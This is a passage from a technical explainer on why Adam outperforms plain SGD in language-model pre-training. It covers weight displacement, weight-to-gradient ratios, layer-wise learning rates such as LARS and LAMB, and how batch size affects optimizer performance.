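$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t\eta_t^2}\;\approx\;\sqrt{1{,}854}\times0.003\;\approx\;0.13$$

Adam's measured change was 0.11 per weight. If all its steps had pointed the same way, the change could have reached about 7.5, the sum of the learning rates. Adam therefore moved about as far as random steps of this size would.

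The calculation shows that a distance of 1,300 is not, by itself, evidence of 1,300 units of progress. Still, the drop in loss from about 10 to 3 suggests that Adam's movement wasn't just random. A small but consistent drift, together with noise that partly reverses itself, would give the same total distance.

Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, looked for reversals in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They compared the direction each weight moved over 1,000 steps with its direction over the next 5,000. If the two were unrelated, half of the weights would keep their direction. In the large weight matrices of Pythia-70M, fewer than half did, while normalization parameters and biases kept their direction more often. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Singh and co-authors,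 which found that the overall direction of the path from initialization settles early, while finer movements oscillate later.

The learning rate strongly affects this kind of movement. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) measured distances between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in the training of diffusion models, a different type of generative model. The weights moved about 68 units per 1,000 steps at a constant learning rate and about 0.85 with a cosine decay. A larger displacement may reflect directed progress, random motion or both, so the paper pairs the distances with loss measurements.

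Weights can also keep moving after a skill has stopped improving. Wilam tracked the model's loss at places where Python's grammar decides the next token, such as the colon after the header of a `for` loop. That loss reached its minimum within the first 4% of training, but the weights kept moving, and the neurons that responded most to each construct kept changing until the end. The result covers only 16 constructs, and the model was presumably still learning other things.

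### How much of the movement is growth in weight norm

Some of the distance is growth in the norm of the weights, which doesn't affect the model's output where the weights are scale-invariant. Random steps tend to increase the norm because a step at right angles to a vector always makes it longer, and in a space with millions of dimensions a random step is almost at right angles to the weight vector.

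The weights must have grown a lot during the Adam run in the 130M example. If they began with a norm of about 230 and moved a distance of 1,300, their final norm was at least 1,070, more than four times the initial one. Glentis and colleagues had set weight decay to zero, so it did not pull the weights back toward zero.

Weight norms also grow in longer runs. In the layer that Wilam measured, the norms of the three weight matrices rose by 81% to 89% over training. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a complete pre-training run with weight decay. The norms of its query and key matrices stopped growing after 120 to 180 billion tokens, when weight decay began to offset the gradient updates. The norms of the value matrices kept rising, but more slowly. The 130M runs trained on only 2.6 billion tokens.

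As the weights grow, a step of the same length changes their direction less. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, tested how much of training depends on this relative step size. Their "effective learning rate" is the learning rate divided by the weight norm, not the multiplier on momentum used here. They trained the same model with four learning-rate schedules and rescaled the weights at every step so that this ratio followed the same course in each run. Across 26 comparisons with various models and optimizers, the median difference in loss was 0.0025. Changing only the random seed in one of the configurations produced differences of 0.011 to 0.016.

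The weight norms in these matched runs were very different, so one model can travel much farther from initialization than another without reaching a lower loss. But transformers aren't exactly scale-invariant, and the match worsened when Liu and colleagues removed the extra query and key normalization, which the original LLaMA design doesn't have. The difference roughly doubled, from 0.0023 to 0.0052.

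Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled*, found that larger relative steps can hurt. They compared weight decay with a method that holds the weight norm fixed. On a schedule that keeps the learning rate constant for most of training, the fixed norm kept the relative steps at their peak. Under weight decay, the norm grew and the steps shrank, but that run lowered its loss faster and finished well ahead. On a cosine schedule, the fixed-norm run started behind but overtook the weight-decay run. Steps that are too small late in training also hurt, so the timing of the movement matters as well as the amount.

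### Whether distance is a cause or a symptom

The idea that an optimizer must travel far predates large language models. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) found that distance from initialization grew with the logarithm of the number of steps early in training. It argued that weights must travel at least a distance $d$ to reach a minimum of width $d$, and that wide minima generalize better. On this view, large-batch training did worse partly because it took too few steps. *The Limit of the Batch Size* (2020) agreed that covering this distance was necessary but argued that it was not enough, because runs that covered the same distance ended at very different minima.

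*ArchitectureIQ* (2026) gives the heuristic that, in runs of about 500 to 2,000 steps, the optimizer with the largest stable cumulative displacement tends to reduce the loss most. "Stable" excludes optimizers that move far because they are diverging. The heuristic estimates Adam's displacement as the learning rate times the number of steps, which is closer to the length of its path than to its distance from the starting point. Because the heuristic comes from short runs on small tasks, it may describe early training well, when almost any downhill movement helps, but be of little use for predicting the results of a full pre-training run.

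Several of the researchers behind the Adam-SGD study later made the weaker claim precise. Glentis, Li and Hong (2026), in *MuonGS*, proved a bound for the Muon optimizer at a constant learning rate $\eta$:

$$\frac{\lVert W_T-W_0\rVert}{\bar r}\;\le\;M\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\eta}{\lVert W_t\rVert}$$

Here $W_t$ is a weight matrix at step $t$, $\bar r$ is its average norm during the run, and $M$ is the largest norm that Muon's update direction can have. If the sum on the right is small, the matrix can't have moved far relative to its size. The paper calls a large enough sum a necessary condition for substantial movement and explicitly doesn't claim that more movement lowers the loss.

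Their experiments fit this interpretation. In a 160M model trained with Muon and no weight decay, raising the learning rate 16-fold increased the sum on the right only from 0.165 to 0.190, because larger steps also made the weights grow faster. With weight decay, the sum reached 0.3 to 0.4 in the best runs, but perplexity improved only from 22.49 to about 22. Doubling a model's capacity for relative movement may therefore help little once the model is already moving enough.

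Plain SGD in the 130M example is at the low end of the range, moving perhaps 15% of its initial norm. The SGD-LL run reached a much better model at a distance of 390, less than a third of the distance Adam moved. There could be a good model even closer that SGD didn't find, so the distances don't prove that SGD's neighbourhood contains only bad ones.

A more informative test is to give plain SGD more steps. If it were stuck for a reason unrelated to speed, extra steps would not help, and its short distance would be a symptom. Glentis and colleagues describe SGD as plateauing at a high loss, but their longer runs on the 130M model show steady improvement:

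| Tokens | Steps | Adam's loss | Plain SGD's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 billion | 5,000 | 3.11 | 5.07 | 63% |
| 10.4 billion | 20,000 | 2.94 | 4.04 | 37% |
| 20.8 billion | 40,000 | 2.89 | 3.70 | 28% |
| 52 billion | 100,000 | 2.85 | 3.40 | 19% |

SGD was improving slowly rather than stuck, as the step-size explanation predicts. But an optimizer that steps in poor directions would also improve slowly, so the table can't distinguish between the two explanations. Even after 100,000 steps, plain SGD had a higher loss than the 3.24 that SGD-LL reached in 5,000.

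## Why pre-training needs large steps: small gradients against large weights

Plain SGD's steps are too short only if the weights have to change by more than those steps allow. The size of the weights gives a scale for judging how much they have to change.

### The weight-to-gradient ratio

A layer's weight-to-gradient ratio is the norm of its weights $W$ divided by the norm of its mini-batch gradient $G$:

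$$R=\frac{\lVert W\rVert}{\lVert G\rVert}$$

Without momentum, one SGD step changes the weights by $\eta G$. Relative to the size of the weights, that change is

$$\frac{\eta\,\lVert G\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert}=\frac{\eta}{R}$$

In the 130M example, Glentis and colleagues measured an average ratio of weight norm to gradient norm of about 23,000. At SGD's tuned learning rate of 0.5, each step changes a layer by $0.5/23{,}000\approx 2.2\times10^{-5}$ of its norm. If all 5,000 steps pointed the same way at the peak learning rate, the layer would change by 11%. Warm-up and decay reduce the average learning rate to half the peak, which lowers this maximum to about 5%.

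An old rule of thumb is that each update should be about a thousandth of the size of the weights, give or take a factor of ten. When the weights are 23,000 times as large as the gradient, this requires a learning rate of 23, or anywhere from 2.3 to 230 allowing for the factor of ten. Plain SGD's learning rate of 0.5 is below this range, while SGD-LL's 100 is within it.

Momentum makes individual steps even shorter. If the gradients were pure noise, the momentum at $\beta=0.9$ would have only 23% of their norm, but successive steps would point in more similar directions, which would make up for their shorter length over the run.

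The 5% ceiling is lower than the distance in the previous section, where plain SGD moved the weights by about 15% of their initial norm, probably because an average ratio understates movement. If the ratio is 2,000 for half of the steps and 44,000 for the other half, the average is 23,000, but the weights move as far as they would at a constant ratio of about 3,800. The ratios may also come from an Adam run, in which weights grow much larger than under SGD, since Glentis and colleagues don't specify the optimizer.

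The distance the weights move gives a separate estimate for SGD. Moving 34 units from a starting norm of about 230 with this schedule requires a typical weight-to-gradient ratio of at most about 8,500, using momentum in place of the gradient. At that ratio, a relative change of $10^{-3}$ per step would take a learning rate of 8.5, still 17 times SGD's limit.

### Ratios in image models and language models

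In the 130M language model, the ratios of different layers ranged from $10^1$ to $10^4$ at initialization and from $10^3$ to $10^5$ during training. For comparison, Glentis and colleagues cite ratios of $10^0$ to $10^3$ from *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (You, Gitman and Ginsburg, 2017), measured at the first training step of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with batch normalization.

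The AlexNet range is probably too wide, because the published measurements seem to have swapped the labels for weights and biases (the constants that a layer adds to its outputs). AlexNet's first fully connected layer has about 37.7 million weights, which normally start with a standard deviation of 0.005 and so have a norm of 30.7. That is exactly the norm listed for the layer's 4,096 biases, and the other layers show the same pattern. With the labels corrected, the ratios for AlexNet's weights run from about 8 to 117, and the highest value, 1,345, belongs to a set of biases.

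This correction widens the gap between the two kinds of model. But the AlexNet numbers come from a single step, and You and colleagues report that the ratio fell rapidly after a few epochs, whereas in the language model it rose after initialization. You and colleagues also used a baseline batch of 512 images, while a batch for the 130M model contains 524,288 next-token predictions. Averaging over 1,024 times as many predictions can shrink a noisy gradient up to 32-fold, so part of the gap may come from the extra averaging rather than from language.

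### Layer-wise learning rates

Yang You and colleagues measured these ratios because SGD was failing on large batches of images. With 4,096 images per batch, AlexNet without batch normalization reached 53.1% accuracy at a learning rate of 0.05, against about 58% with small batches, and it learned nothing at 0.07. They attributed this to differences between layers, since the same learning rate can be far too high for a layer with a low ratio and still too low for a layer with a high one.

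Their method, Layer-wise Adaptive Rate Scaling (LARS), gives each layer a learning rate in proportion to its ratio:

$$\lambda=\rho\,\frac{\lVert W\rVert}{\lVert G\rVert},\qquad \Delta W=-\gamma\,\lambda\,G$$

Here $\gamma$ is a global learning rate and $\rho$ is a "trust coefficient", set to 0.001. The gradient norm cancels, so the update has length $\gamma\rho\lVert W\rVert$ whatever the size of the gradient. With $\gamma=10$, each new gradient moves a layer by 1% of its weight norm, before momentum adds the effect of earlier gradients. With this update rule, AlexNet reached 58.5% accuracy with batches of 4,096 images and 58.2% with batches of 8,192, a size at which ordinary SGD had reached only 44.8%.

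With $\gamma=1$, the same rule would give the 130M language model a learning rate of 23 at the average ratio, 2.3 at the lowest ratio in the run (2,300), and 220 at the highest (220,000). Even the lowest of these learning rates exceeds 0.5, where plain SGD reaches its limit.

According to *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, LARS is more commonly associated with image models but influenced later optimizers for transformers, especially LAMB. LAMB scales each layer's update as LARS does, but starts from Adam's update instead of the gradient. You, Li and colleagues introduced LAMB in *Large Batch Optimization for Deep Learning* (2019) and compared it with LARS on BERT, an early transformer language model. They pre-trained BERT at different batch sizes, fine-tuned it to answer questions and scored the answers. The published baseline score was 90.4.

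| Sequences per batch | LARS | LAMB |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 90.7 | 91.8 |
| 8,192 | 90.5 | 91.3 |
| 16,384 | 89.6 | 91.3 |
| 32,768 | diverged | 91.5 |

LARS is SGD with momentum and a separate learning rate for each layer, so a form of SGD was already pre-training a transformer about as well as the baseline in 2019. For most of the run, each batch of 8,192 sequences held about a million tokens, roughly the batch size at which plain SGD does badly in the LLaMA experiments. This supports the idea that larger relative steps help SGD. The evidence is indirect, because the score measures question answering after fine-tuning, not pre-training loss. LARS also normalizes every layer at every step, which removes sudden jumps in gradient size as well as making the steps larger. LAMB did better at every batch size, so Adam's scaling of individual parameters probably helped too.

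### Why the output layer's gradient is small

Glentis and colleagues explain the high ratio in language models by splitting the gradient into contributions from each token class. The output layer is the simplest case. Averaging its gradient, given earlier for a single position, over a batch of $B$ token positions gives, for token $j$'s weight vector,

$$g_j=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(p_j(h_b)-\mathbf 1\{y_b=j\}\big)\,h_b$$

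where $h_b$ and $y_b$ are the hidden vector and the actual next token at position $b$, and $p_j$ is again the model's probability for token $j$. The indicator $\mathbf 1\{y_b=j\}$ equals 1 when token $j$ comes next and 0 otherwise. In the theory, $B$ counts token positions instead of sequences and treats them as independent samples.

**Frequent tokens.** Let $q_j(h)$ be the true probability that token $j$ comes next after a context with hidden vector $h$. The expected gradient at that position is $(p_j(h)-q_j(h))\,h$, which is zero if the model's probability $p_j(h)$ is correct, even when the next token is uncertain.

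Suppose "the" comes next 30% of the time in a certain kind of context, and the model gives it a probability of 30%. The factor in front of $h$ is then $-0.7$ in 30% of cases and $+0.3$ in the rest, so its average is zero and its standard deviation is 0.46. Averaging over 100 such positions reduces the standard deviation to 0.046, and averaging over 10,000 reduces it to 0.0046. Once the model predicts a frequent token well, the token's gradient is mostly noise, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size.

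**Rare tokens.** Here it helps to separate the positions where the token occurs from the model's background probability for it:

$$g_j=\underbrace{\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}p_j(h_b)\,h_b}_{\text{background}}-\underbrace{\frac1B\sum_{b:\,y_b=j}h_b}_{\text{occurrences}}$$

Both sums are small for a rare token. A token with a frequency of one in a million appears about once every two batches of 524,288 positions, and each appearance adds only $h/524{,}288$ to the gradient.

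### The bound and its assumptions

Each token class has its own weight vector in the output layer, so the squared norm of the whole gradient is the sum of the squared norms of the $g_j$. Glentis and colleagues divide the vocabulary into a frequent set $\mathcal H$ and a rare set $\mathcal T$, and prove that

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb E\lVert G\rVert^2\;\le\;&\underbrace{\Big(1+\frac1B\Big)\sum_{j\in\mathcal H}\varepsilon_j^2}_{\text{errors on frequent tokens}}+\underbrace{\frac1B\,\mathbb E\lVert h\rVert^2}_{\text{chance}}\\
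&+\underbrace{\Big(\frac2B+2c_q\Big)\sum_{j\in\mathcal T}q_j s_j^2}_{\text{occurrences of rare tokens}}+\underbrace{2\sum_{j\in\mathcal T}\mathbb E\big[p_j(h)^2\lVert h\rVert^2\big]}_{\text{background}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol $\mathbb E$ denotes an average over the data, and $q_j$ is the overall frequency of token $j$.

| Term | What it measures | When it is small |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon_j^2=\mathbb E\lVert(p_j(h)-q_j(h))\,h\rVert^2$ | Systematic errors on a frequent token | The model's probabilities are accurate |
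| $\frac1B\,\mathbb E\lVert h\rVert^2$ | Chance in which token comes next | The batch is large |
| $\big(\frac2B+2c_q\big)\sum q_js_j^2$ | Occurrences of rare tokens | The batch is large and the rare tokens really are rare |
| $2\sum\mathbb E[p_j(h)^2\lVert h\rVert^2]$ | Background probability of rare tokens | The model gives them little probability |

In the third row, $c_q$ is the highest frequency of any token in the rare set, and $s_j^2$ is the average of $\lVert h\rVert^2$ over positions where $j$ is the next token.

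The inequality holds for any division of the vocabulary and any optimizer, but it explains a small gradient only if some division makes all four terms small at once. To argue that such a division exists, Glentis and colleagues sorted the tokens into ten groups by frequency and tracked each group's loss. The model had a lower loss on the eight most frequent groups, which they treat as $\mathcal H$, than on the two rarest.

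However, loss is an imperfect guide to $\varepsilon_j$. If a token comes next half the time and the model assigns it 50% probability, the loss when it appears is 0.69, but the expected gradient is zero. If another token always comes next and the model assigns it 90%, the loss is only 0.105, but the expected gradient is not zero. Low loss on frequent tokens therefore doesn't show that their expected gradients are small.

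In the other layers, all token classes share the same weights, so their contributions to the gradient overlap. An additional factor, $\kappa$, accounts for the effect of this overlap on the squared gradient norm. It is exactly 1 for the output layer and could be as high as 32,000, the vocabulary size, if every contribution pointed the same way. Measuring it directly would take 32,000 backward passes. Glentis and colleagues estimated it from 16, in which they gave each class's contribution a random sign.

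Their estimates ranged from 0.72 to 2.75 across the input embedding and three of the twelve transformer layers, for both Adam and SGD. Overlap therefore makes the gradient norm at most about 1.7 times as large ($\sqrt{2.75}$), compared with 179 times in the worst case. This removes an obvious objection to extending the result beyond the output layer, but it doesn't show that the four terms are small in the other layers, where matrices that depend on the rest of the network replace $h$.

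The bound also applies when the vocabulary isn't skewed. If every token is frequent, the terms for rare tokens disappear, and the gradient is small whenever the batch is large and the model's probabilities are accurate. This is consistent with an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained a GPT-style model on the human genome, using a vocabulary of five tokens with near-uniform frequencies, and Adam still beat SGD.

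### Testing the bound with larger batches

Glentis and colleagues also derive a simple rule for how the ratio should change with the batch. Under extra assumptions, the output layer's expected gradient norm is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt B$. If the weight norm doesn't fall below some fixed value, the expected ratio must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt B$. From 64 to 65,536 sequences, that would be a 32-fold increase. The measured average grew only about tenfold:

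| Sequences per batch | Lowest ratio in the run | Highest ratio | Average | Average expected from $\sqrt B$ growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,500 | 19,000 | 5,900 | 5,900 |
| 2,048 | 2,300 | 220,000 | 23,000 | 33,000 |
| 65,536 | 2,600 | 490,000 | 58,000 | 189,000 |

The direction matches the theory and fits the finding of Srećković and colleagues that well-tuned SGD can match Adam at small batch sizes. But the growth is slower than the rule implies, and it slows further as the batch gets larger. This suggests that at least one of the assumptions fails, though three measurements can't strictly refute a lower bound with an unspecified constant, and the averages may not be for the output layer alone.

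The weakest assumption is that the frequent tokens' total squared error, $\sum\varepsilon_j^2$, is at most a constant divided by $B$. For a given model, though, $\varepsilon_j$ depends on how accurate the probabilities are, so averaging over 1,024 times as many sequences doesn't reduce it. The assumption thus builds in much of the $\sqrt B$ growth it is supposed to explain.

A second assumption makes this worse by requiring the frequency cut-off for rare tokens to shrink in proportion to $1/B$. If "rare" means less than one in 1,000 at 64 sequences, it must mean less than about one in a million at 65,536. Many tokens then move from the rare set to the frequent set, where the theory requires accurate predictions, even though the model predicts infrequent tokens worst.

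To estimate the systematic part of the gradient, a simple model treats the squared gradient norm as a fixed systematic part plus noise proportional to $1/B$, and holds the weight norm constant. Fitted to the averages at 64 and 2,048 sequences, it predicts a ratio of weight norm to gradient norm of about 31,000 at 65,536 sequences, while pure noise would give 189,000. The measured ratio of 58,000 is closer to the model's prediction, so the systematic part probably shrinks a little in runs with larger batches, but much more slowly than the pure-noise assumption requires. This estimate is very rough because it applies the model to averages over whole runs.

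The highest ratio in a run grew 26-fold, close to the 32-fold increase expected from noise, while the lowest grew only 1.7-fold. The lowest ratios probably come from early training, when the model's probabilities are still badly wrong and most sequences push the weights in similar directions, which a larger batch can't average away. In a talk about the study, Hong gave a looser bound, in which the gradient norm is at most a term of order $1/\sqrt B$ plus a second term that depends on how the vocabulary is divided. This bound allows the ratio to level off as the batch grows, as the measurements suggest it does.

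### Does a small gradient call for a large step?

A small gradient doesn't by itself make a large effective learning rate necessary, because gradients are also small near a good solution, where the weights need little change. Hong concludes that a large rate is "unavoidable" because the gradient norm in pre-training is "structurally tiny", but the theory attributes part of the small gradient to tokens that the model already predicts well. Larger steps along that part would mostly amplify noise.

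The ratio can also overstate how large a step is safe. The LAMB paper (You et al.) suggests that it can estimate the inverse of the gradient's Lipschitz constant. This constant limits how fast the gradient can change as the weights move, and gradient descent on a simple bowl-shaped loss diverges when the learning rate is more than twice the constant's inverse.

For a single weight $w=100$ with the loss $\tfrac12 w^2$, the gradient is 100 and the weight-to-gradient ratio is 1. A learning rate of 1 reaches the minimum in one step, so the ratio gives the best learning rate exactly. If the loss is $\tfrac12(w-99)^2$ instead, the gradient at $w=100$ is 1 and the ratio is 100. The best learning rate is still 1, and anything above 2 diverges. The ratio is 100 times too high because the weight only has to change by 1%.

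The ratio is therefore good evidence that SGD at a learning rate of 0.5 can't change the weights by much more than a tenth of their norm in 5,000 steps. Pre-training starts from random weights, so it plausibly requires a large change, but the ratio doesn't show how much change is needed.

A larger batch raises the ratio of weight norm to gradient norm partly by removing noise from the gradient, which doesn't change how far the weights have to move. *Large Batch Training Does Not Need Warmup* (2020) proposes a variant of LARS that divides a layer's weight norm by the average norm of the individual samples' gradients, rather than the norm of their average. Noise that cancels within a batch therefore no longer raises the learning rate. The method instead raises the rate in proportion to the batch size. The paper reports that this allowed training with large batches on ImageNet without warm-up.

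Finally, a small relative change in a matrix can still have a large effect. The weight-to-gradient ratio uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, argue for scaling updates by the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For a random $768\times768$ matrix with entries of standard deviation 0.02, the Frobenius norm is about 15.4 and the spectral norm about 1.1.

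An update spread evenly across all directions changes the spectral and Frobenius norms by similar proportions. If the update is concentrated in a single direction, its spectral norm equals its Frobenius norm, so its relative effect on the spectral norm is about 14 times as large. A total change of 11% in the Frobenius norm would then be about 1.5 times the original spectral norm. This may partly explain how plain SGD lowered the loss from 10.4 to 5.07 while the weights stayed so close to their starting point.

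## Many small steps or a few large ones: the role of batch size

In the 130M example, plain SGD is limited to 5,000 steps and a learning rate of at most 0.5. Smaller batches would allow more steps on the same text.

### Steps at a fixed token budget

A run that trains on $T$ tokens with $B$ tokens per batch takes $T/B$ steps. For a fixed $T$, cutting the batch from 524,288 tokens to 1,024 increases the number of steps from 5,000 to 2.56 million.

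One way to compare such runs is to add up the effective learning rates of all the steps. If a component of the gradient stayed constant throughout, SGD would move the weights along it by this sum times the component's size. With warm-up and cosine decay, the sum is half the peak rate times the number of steps.

| Run on 2.6 billion tokens | Steps | Peak effective rate | Cumulative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
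| Plain SGD, 524,288 tokens per batch | 5,000 | 0.5 | 1,250 |
| SGD-LL, 524,288 tokens per batch | 5,000 | 100 | at most 250,000 |
| Adam, 524,288 tokens per batch | 5,000 | about 340 | about 850,000 |
| Plain SGD, 1,024 tokens per batch | 2,560,000 | 0.5 | 640,000 |

The Adam row uses the typical rate from the earlier worked example, so it is only a rough guide. The last row assumes that SGD can still use a rate of 0.5 when each gradient is much noisier. If it can, small batches bring SGD's cumulative rate close to Adam's without any change to the optimizer.

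In the longer runs by Glentis and colleagues, 100,000 steps of plain SGD still fell short of 5,000 steps of SGD-LL. Plain SGD's cumulative learning rate had reached only 25,000, a tenth of what SGD-LL could accumulate, which helps explain the gap.

*Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) uses the toy loss $x+10y^2$ to show why the number of steps matters when the learning rate is capped. Ignoring noise, each gradient step multiplies $y$, the steep direction, by $1-20\eta$, so $y$ diverges if the learning rate $\eta$ exceeds 0.1. Each step lowers $x$, the shallow direction, by only $\eta$, so ten steps can lower $x$ by at most 1, and a hundred steps by at most 10.

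### How Adam's effective rate grows with the batch

Adam's effective rate rises with the batch size even if nobody changes its settings. For one parameter, let $\mu$ be the average gradient entry over all the data and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the entry for a single token. If tokens are independent, the expected square of the mini-batch gradient is $\mu^2+\sigma^2/B$. When noise dominates, the second term is much larger than the first, so $\sqrt v\approx\sigma/\sqrt B$ and

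$$\frac{\eta}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}\;\approx\;\frac{\eta\sqrt B}{\sigma}$$

Going from 1,024 to 524,288 tokens multiplies this rate by $\sqrt{512}\approx23$. SGD's rate stays where it was.

A factor of 23 doesn't make up for 512 times fewer steps, so the rest has to come from the base learning rate. The table shows the total movement over a whole run, split into the part that follows the average gradient and the part that is noise.

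| | Movement along the average gradient | Squared random movement | Base rate that keeps both constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | $\eta\mu\cdot T/B$ | $\eta^2\sigma^2/B\cdot T/B$ | proportional to $B$ |
| Adam, noise dominant | $\eta\mu\sqrt B/\sigma\cdot T/B$ | $\eta^2\cdot T/B$ | proportional to $\sqrt B$ |

When the batch grows 512-fold, Adam's base rate has to rise 23-fold and SGD's has to rise 512-fold. *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* applied this linear rule for SGD to image models. In the 130M example, the rule would raise SGD's rate from 0.5 at 1,024 tokens to 256 at 524,288 tokens, which is the same order of magnitude as SGD-LL's 100 and far above the rate at which plain SGD diverges.

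Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, derive a related result for sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam that moves every parameter by exactly $\eta$ against the sign of its gradient. A noisy gradient sometimes has the wrong sign, and those steps cancel some of the right ones. With Gaussian noise, the average move per step is

$$\eta\,\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac B2}\;\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

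where erf is the error function, which rises almost in a straight line from 0 and then levels off at 1. For a parameter whose average gradient is 1% of the single-token noise, the numbers are:

| Tokens per batch | Chance that the sign is right | Average move, as a share of $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 84.1% | 68% |
| 40,000 | 97.7% | 95% |

With sign updates, the average move grows like $\sqrt B$ until the sign of the gradient estimate is almost always right, and after that a larger batch adds almost nothing. SGD's average move is $\eta\mu$ at every batch size.

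Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues show that, on a simple bowl-shaped loss, noise doesn't slow SGD's initial descent but raises the level at which its loss settles, in proportion to $\sigma^2$. With sign descent, noise slows the descent and raises the final level only in proportion to $\sigma$. A short pre-training run stops long before the loss settles, so noisy small batches do SGD little harm.

The formula assumes noise of constant size and no momentum, and it describes sign descent rather than Adam, though the two are closely related. Orvieto (2026), in *Training LLMs*, reports that well-tuned sign descent with momentum closed 96% of the gap between SGD and Adam but was 25% slower than Adam.

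### Small-batch SGD on language models

Srećković and colleagues tested the effect of batch size on a 160M-parameter transformer, with 1.3 billion tokens per run and sequences of 512 tokens. They tuned learning rate and momentum for both optimizers and capped the overall gradient norm at 1. The table gives cumulative rates relative to the run with 64 sequences.

| Sequences per batch | Steps | Adam's perplexity | SGD's perplexity | Adam's cumulative rate | SGD's cumulative rate |
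|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 39,700 | 28.77 | 30.76 | 1 | 1 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 28.20 | 33.08 | about 1 | 0.5 |
| 1,024 | 2,500 | 29.36 | 65.94 | about 1.25 | 0.025 |

The last two columns are calculated from the best settings. Adam's best base rate rose from 0.001 to 0.005, and the calculation also includes the $\sqrt B$ growth derived above. These two increases almost offset the smaller number of steps, which fits Adam's nearly constant perplexity. SGD's best learning rate was 0.5, then 1, then 0.5, so it didn't rise overall to compensate.

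The SGD column assumes the older form of momentum, which omits the factor $1-\beta$. The paper uses this form for its variant of SGD with a different kind of clipping. The effective rates are then 25, 50 and 10. If the plain SGD runs did include the factor, the cumulative rate would fall 16-fold instead of 40-fold.

With a batch size of 64 sequences, SGD's perplexity was still 7% higher than Adam's, and its loss was about 2% higher. At 1,024 sequences, its perplexity was more than twice Adam's. Clipping made no difference to SGD at the small batch size, but without it the large-batch runs diverged.

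A larger batch also means fewer steps in this comparison, so batch size and step count change together. Srećković and colleagues therefore ran a second set of experiments with 8 to 1,024 sequences per batch, each 2,048 tokens long, and between 2,500 and 160,000 steps. With the number of tokens fixed, Adam improved with batch size up to a point, while SGD got steadily worse. With the number of steps fixed, a larger batch means more text in total. Adam made faster progress per step with the extra text, but SGD gained much less, so the gap grew with batch size. Longer training narrowed the gap, and SGD matched or beat Adam when the runs were long enough.

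Srećković and colleagues conclude that SGD's critical batch size is close to 1. Above its critical batch size, an optimizer's progress per step no longer grows enough to make up for the extra tokens.

They also trained two larger models, and SGD beat Adam on both:

- A 410M model, with 8 sequences of 2,048 tokens per batch, for 500,000 steps.
- A 1B model, with 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch, for 850,000 steps.

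Both used 16,384 tokens per step, about 3% of the batch in the 130M example.

Adam was probably at a disadvantage in these two runs because its $\beta_2$ stayed at 0.95, which halves a gradient's weight in $v$ every 13 or 14 steps, or about 220,000 tokens. Marek and colleagues found that this half-life should stay constant in tokens, so $\beta_2$ should rise as the batch shrinks. By their rule, a value of 0.95 at 524,288 tokens per batch becomes $0.95^{1/32}\approx0.998$ at 16,384. Zhang and colleagues saw the same effect on a 50M model, where Adam matched SGD with $\beta_2$ raised to 0.999 at 16 sequences per batch and to 0.9999 at one. Small-batch SGD is therefore better described as matching Adam than as beating it.

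Zhang and colleagues go too far in suggesting that Adam does well there because it turns into SGD as $\beta_2$ approaches 1. A $\beta_2$ near 1 makes each parameter's $v$ change very slowly, but $v$ still differs between parameters, and so do the effective rates.

### Batches of a single sequence

Marek and colleagues went down to one sequence per batch and dropped momentum. On a small model with 30 million active parameters, they tuned SGD, Adam, Muon and Adafactor (a variant of Adam that needs less memory) at seven batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 sequences. The four optimizers had similar losses at the smallest batch. As the batch grew, they all got worse and the differences between them widened.

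As the batch size grew from 1 to 1,024 sequences, Adam's best learning rate rose about threefold, far less than the 32-fold rise that the square-root rule predicts. Even if the shrinking $\sqrt v$ raised the effective rate another 32-fold, the total increase would be only about 100-fold, while the number of steps fell 1,024-fold. By this estimate, Adam's cumulative rate fell to about a tenth, which may help explain why large batches also hurt Adam in these experiments.

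Marek and colleagues then trained two larger models:

| | 124M model | 1.3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 2.5 billion | 10 billion |
| SGD, one sequence per batch | 1,024 tokens, about 2.4 million steps | 2,048 tokens, about 4.9 million steps |
| AdamW, 512 sequences per batch | about 4,800 steps, tuned learning rate | about 9,500 steps, GPT-3's default settings |
| Result | SGD slightly worse | SGD level with AdamW |

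The 1.3B result is weaker evidence than the 124M result, though it looks more impressive. Tuning every optimizer at 1.3B would have taken too much compute, so AdamW ran with default settings while SGD got the best of four learning rates. Adam and Adafactor with one sequence per batch both beat that AdamW baseline, so a better AdamW run was probably possible. The 124M comparison is fairer, and its budget and both batch sizes nearly match those in the first table in this section. There, SGD without momentum came close to tuned AdamW over 2.4 million steps but didn't quite match it.

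### Heavy-tailed noise

These results are hard to reconcile with an older explanation of the gap, that Adam copes better with noise. In 2020, Jingzhao Zhang and co-authors observed that the errors in mini-batch gradients have heavier tails on language tasks than on image tasks. An error of ten standard deviations practically never happens under Gaussian noise but can occur regularly under heavy-tailed noise. SGD's step grows in proportion to the gradient, so one such batch can push the weights far from where they should be, while Adam and gradient clipping limit the damage.

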